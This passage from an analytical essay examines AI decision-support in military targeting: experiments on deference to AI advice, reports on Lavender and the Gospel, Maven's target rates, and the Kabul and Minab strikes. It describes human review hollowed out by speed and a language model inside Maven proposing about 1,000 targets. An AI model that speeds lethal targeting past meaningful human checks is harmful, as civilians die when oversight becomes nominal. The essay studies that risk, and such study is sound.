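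*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in a laboratory study of 135 people and 67.3 per cent in an online study of 423. In those cases of disagreement, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

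Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting. "Overtrust" is also a little harsh, because the participants had only a fading memory that they were not confident in, and it was not foolish to give weight to a second opinion that seemed competent. People who were surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it. The cadets, by contrast, had a guide that let them check the aircraft's features. That may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the studies measured deference in different ways.

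Less evidence is available on what happens after months of use. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If officers do the same, a reviewer who has used one targeting aid for a long time will be a less independent check on it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethics, is more reassuring. Participants often questioned whether a robot could give moral advice, and none reported following it blindly. But people do not always know how much advice has influenced them, so their reports are weaker evidence than their choices would be.

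### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious wartime allegations about human review concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza: Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants, and the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew from checking a sample that about one in ten was a mistake. They also said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Abraham had reported in November 2023 that the Gospel produced targets much faster than the army previously could.

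The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of reviews that lasted seconds. Based on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they call those reports "likely incorrect" and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. But they say this in a footnote to a paper about something else, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records of who approved what and how quickly.

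The two explanations are compatible. If commanders lower the confidence they require, more civilians will appear on the list, however carefully officers review it. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. If officers mainly checked whether the target was a man, spending an hour on the check would not have shown them that he was a civilian.

### What makes review work

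Reviewers need to be free to disagree with the system. The Patriot crews worked in an organisation that rewarded speed and trust. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual is biased. None of these experiments put participants under a commander who wanted more targets by the evening, so they may well underestimate the pressure to agree.

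Training seems to help if it covers the system's known faults and includes cases the system gets wrong. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. Such training matters more as systems improve, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more errors when an aid is consistently accurate. In the invented example, a better system might produce 80 faulty results instead of 143. If its reliability made the reviewer careless and the share caught fell from half to a tenth, 72 would still get through, one more than before. Armies could measure how many errors their officers catch by planting known ones among real recommendations.

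Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask. This approach reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. It is unlikely to be enough for targeting, because Holbrook's own participants chose an answer before they got the robot's, and most still changed theirs when the two differed.

Those participants could also look at the final image for as long as they liked before giving their first answer, but this helped them little because the symbol was no longer there. An officer with a whole afternoon to study a recommendation is in much the same position if the only material available is what the system has already selected. Extra time is most useful when officers can use it to get information from elsewhere, such as by sending another drone or calling someone who knows the street.

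## Whether faster decisions endanger civilians

Supporters of AI-DSS say that faster decisions give people more time to be careful, but an army can also use the saved time to attack more targets. In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers who each work twelve hours have 7,200 minutes in total. They can spend 72 minutes on each of 100 targets, but only about 7 minutes on each of 1,000.

Software can also shorten the check of each target, for instance by showing a new satellite image next to the old file. But if it produces ten times as many targets, checking has to become ten times quicker for the review to stay as thorough, and watching how civilians move around a building will not speed up that much. Reviewers therefore gain time only if commanders limit the number of targets or add staff as fast as the list grows.

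The numbers are more realistic than they look. According to techyes (2026), an unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had let the United States go from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise this to 5,000. The official measured the gain by the number of targets, not by the time available to review them. With 5,000 targets, the ten reviewers would have less than a minute and a half for each, though 5,000 is one person's estimate and a large military can assign far more than ten people.

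A faster pace of strikes can also kill more civilians even if everyone is just as careful. If one strike in 500 hits the wrong building however long the staff spends on it, an army that makes 100 strikes a day will hit a wrong building about every five days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit two a day. Supporters of faster decisions can answer that the faster army will finish its target list sooner and make no more strikes in total.

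That answer works only if the war ends once the targets on the list have been hit. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November, so speed did not make it short, though one war proves little about others.

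### Plans made in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human teams planned responses to simulated battle problems. That September, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force told reporters that the software had produced plans in about ten seconds, while human planners needed about 16 minutes. But he said some of the software's plans were not completely viable.

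The Air Force gave a more favourable account of the third experiment. It judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans from human teams, who took about 19 minutes. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the Air Force identified the best program only after seeing the results. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that plans can be made faster without being worse.

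These results are much weaker evidence about harm to civilians, since a plan can be tactically valid and still kill people in the house next door. They also don't settle Stewart and Hinds's point that people learn by planning. Reviewing the plans can also use up the time saved. If a program offers ten plans and an officer spends a minute and a half on each, the review takes 15 of the 16 minutes saved.

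### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Intelligence then warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a place that American drone crews associated with the local branch of Islamic State, and they followed it for about eight hours.

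The crews saw the driver pick up and drop off other men and load containers that the crews thought held explosives. In the late afternoon the car pulled into a courtyard in a residential area near the airport, and a drone fired a missile at it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

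General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command and was responsible for the strike, admitted the mistake on 17 September. He said the military had expected an imminent attack and so had no time to establish a pattern of life, as it would have done before a planned strike. His explanation is close to Stewart and Hinds's argument. A few days of watching would probably have shown that Ahmadi's trips were part of an ordinary job.

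The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, emphasized other causes in a review that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, which is reading new information as support for what one already believes. Crews who thought they were following a bomber interpreted eight hours of errands as preparations for an attack. Said also found that the drone video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss at the time.

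The strike team had already watched the car for eight hours, and another eight with the same assumption might only have given them more footage to misread. One of Said's remedies was to include people in the strike team whose job was to challenge its conclusions, which takes some time but much less than days of surveillance.

The Kabul case therefore supports the essay's claim that haste removes useful checks, but not its claim that AI makes haste worse, since AI advice was not the reported cause. Supporters of AI can also cite the case, because a program that recognised children in drone video might have raised an alarm in those two minutes.

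### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school had just told parents that it was closing because of the war. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, reports that many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. Several parents were among the dead.

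Airwars has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same two figures. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, but the county prosecutor lowered the number in April, after a detailed investigation, to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Higher figures, such as the 175 reported by Defense One (2026) in March, predate that correction.

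The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Most of what is public about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

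#### The outdated record

These officials largely agree that the original fault lay in American records, which still listed the school as a military base because it had once been part of one. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that preliminary findings held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data.

According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share the information. The site also appeared online as a school, and satellite images showed its playgrounds. An officer would have needed only minutes to find this out.

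Speed alone does not explain the mistake, because a slow staff that relied on the same record would also have made it. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. But a fast pace makes it less likely that anyone will look beyond the record, and the pace that day was extreme. The language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such material is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

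#### Maven's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The article calls AI's role unclear, but it also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

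Bloomberg gave a more detailed account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

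The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to. "Human error" can include officers trusting Maven too much, and Maven could have based a recommendation on an old record. The accounts differ over whether the technology contributed. Bloomberg's sources had worked on the review and spoke months later, so they were probably better informed than officials speaking less than two weeks after the strike. But they too were anonymous, and people inside a review may have reasons to blame software or another department. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, gave his own assessment in October that a human had made the final decision, which is consistent with both accounts.

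It is unclear whether the same officers would have caught the mistake without Maven. Comparing strikes with and without the system won't answer this, because Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). The school strike is also only one known disaster in a very large campaign, so it cannot show whether the rate of mistakes rose.

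The staff cuts are easier to connect to the essay's argument about time. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. As an illustration, if all nine had spent twelve hours on the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had about six and a half minutes for each, while 40 people would have had almost 29. The centre could not realistically have checked every target, but the Pentagon cut the number of specialists in civilian protection while increasing the number of targets.

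#### What the UN mission found

The only detailed official findings made public are from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission said American forces did not do "everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military objective. It called this more than negligence because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

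These findings come from a fact-finding mission, not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission relied partly on civil society organisations when it examined the outdated intelligence, and they considered failures of verification the most likely explanation.

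The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, AsiaOne reports. If planners targeted the school only because of an old record, they could have checked that record long before the war, and the rush on the first day mattered less. If they thought a commander was inside, they may have believed they had only hours to strike. Both may be true, since a report of a commander would have seemed more credible at a building listed as a base. The Pentagon's unpublished findings could show whether the old record or the report of a commander mattered more.

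Timing probably also mattered because parents were already collecting their children when the missiles hit. A few hours later, the building might have been almost empty, even if nobody had corrected the record. Stewart and Hinds argue that slower decisions give civilians a chance to leave, and Minab is an example of what happens when they have too little time. But the attackers had a military reason to strike many sites at once, before Iranian forces could disperse.

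#### Using AI to check targets

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This puts the supporters' reply into practice, because the software now has to speed up the checks as well as the search for targets. It could work well against the kind of fault found in Minab, since a program could compare 1,000 proposed buildings in a morning with recent satellite images, public maps and analysts' old notes. But if it draws only on the same uncorrected database, it will miss the same mistakes.

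Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis warned that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that would prevent them. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than settling whether a person or a machine decides.

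Such checking has been far slower than targeting. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but American and Israeli forces had already attacked 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Without these steps, an army can repeat a mistake many times before it learns what went wrong.

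### When waiting costs lives

Supporters of faster decisions are right that delay can kill too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rocket launcher fires on a town every ten minutes and kills one person each time on average. An officer could spend half an hour checking whether a family of five is in the house beside the launcher. The check would lower the chance of killing the family from 20 to 5 per cent, which saves 0.75 lives on average, but the launcher would kill an average of three people in the town during that time. On those numbers the officer should attack sooner, and a tool that did the same check in two minutes would be very valuable.

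If the launcher has run out of rockets and cannot move, the same half-hour delay does no harm. The value of speed therefore varies greatly between targets, so an army's average pace is a poor guide to how long it should spend on any one of them. Under the law, which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger of waiting.

The commanders in Kabul believed the situation was urgent. If the Corolla had been carrying a bomb to the crowded airport, another day of watching could have led to more deaths than the strike caused. But their sense of urgency and their choice of target both came from the mistaken belief that the car contained a bomb. Officers who make that mistake will also think they have no time to check, so a team should question a claim that time is short as carefully as it questions the identification of the target.

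In March Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed can matter against a mobile launcher, but it is a weak reason to rush a decision about a school. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the building for military purposes, so taking time to check it would not have delayed a response to an attack from there. The disadvantage of deliberately slowing some decisions, as the ICRC recommends, would be smallest for buildings like this one, which do not move and which military staff can check before a war begins.
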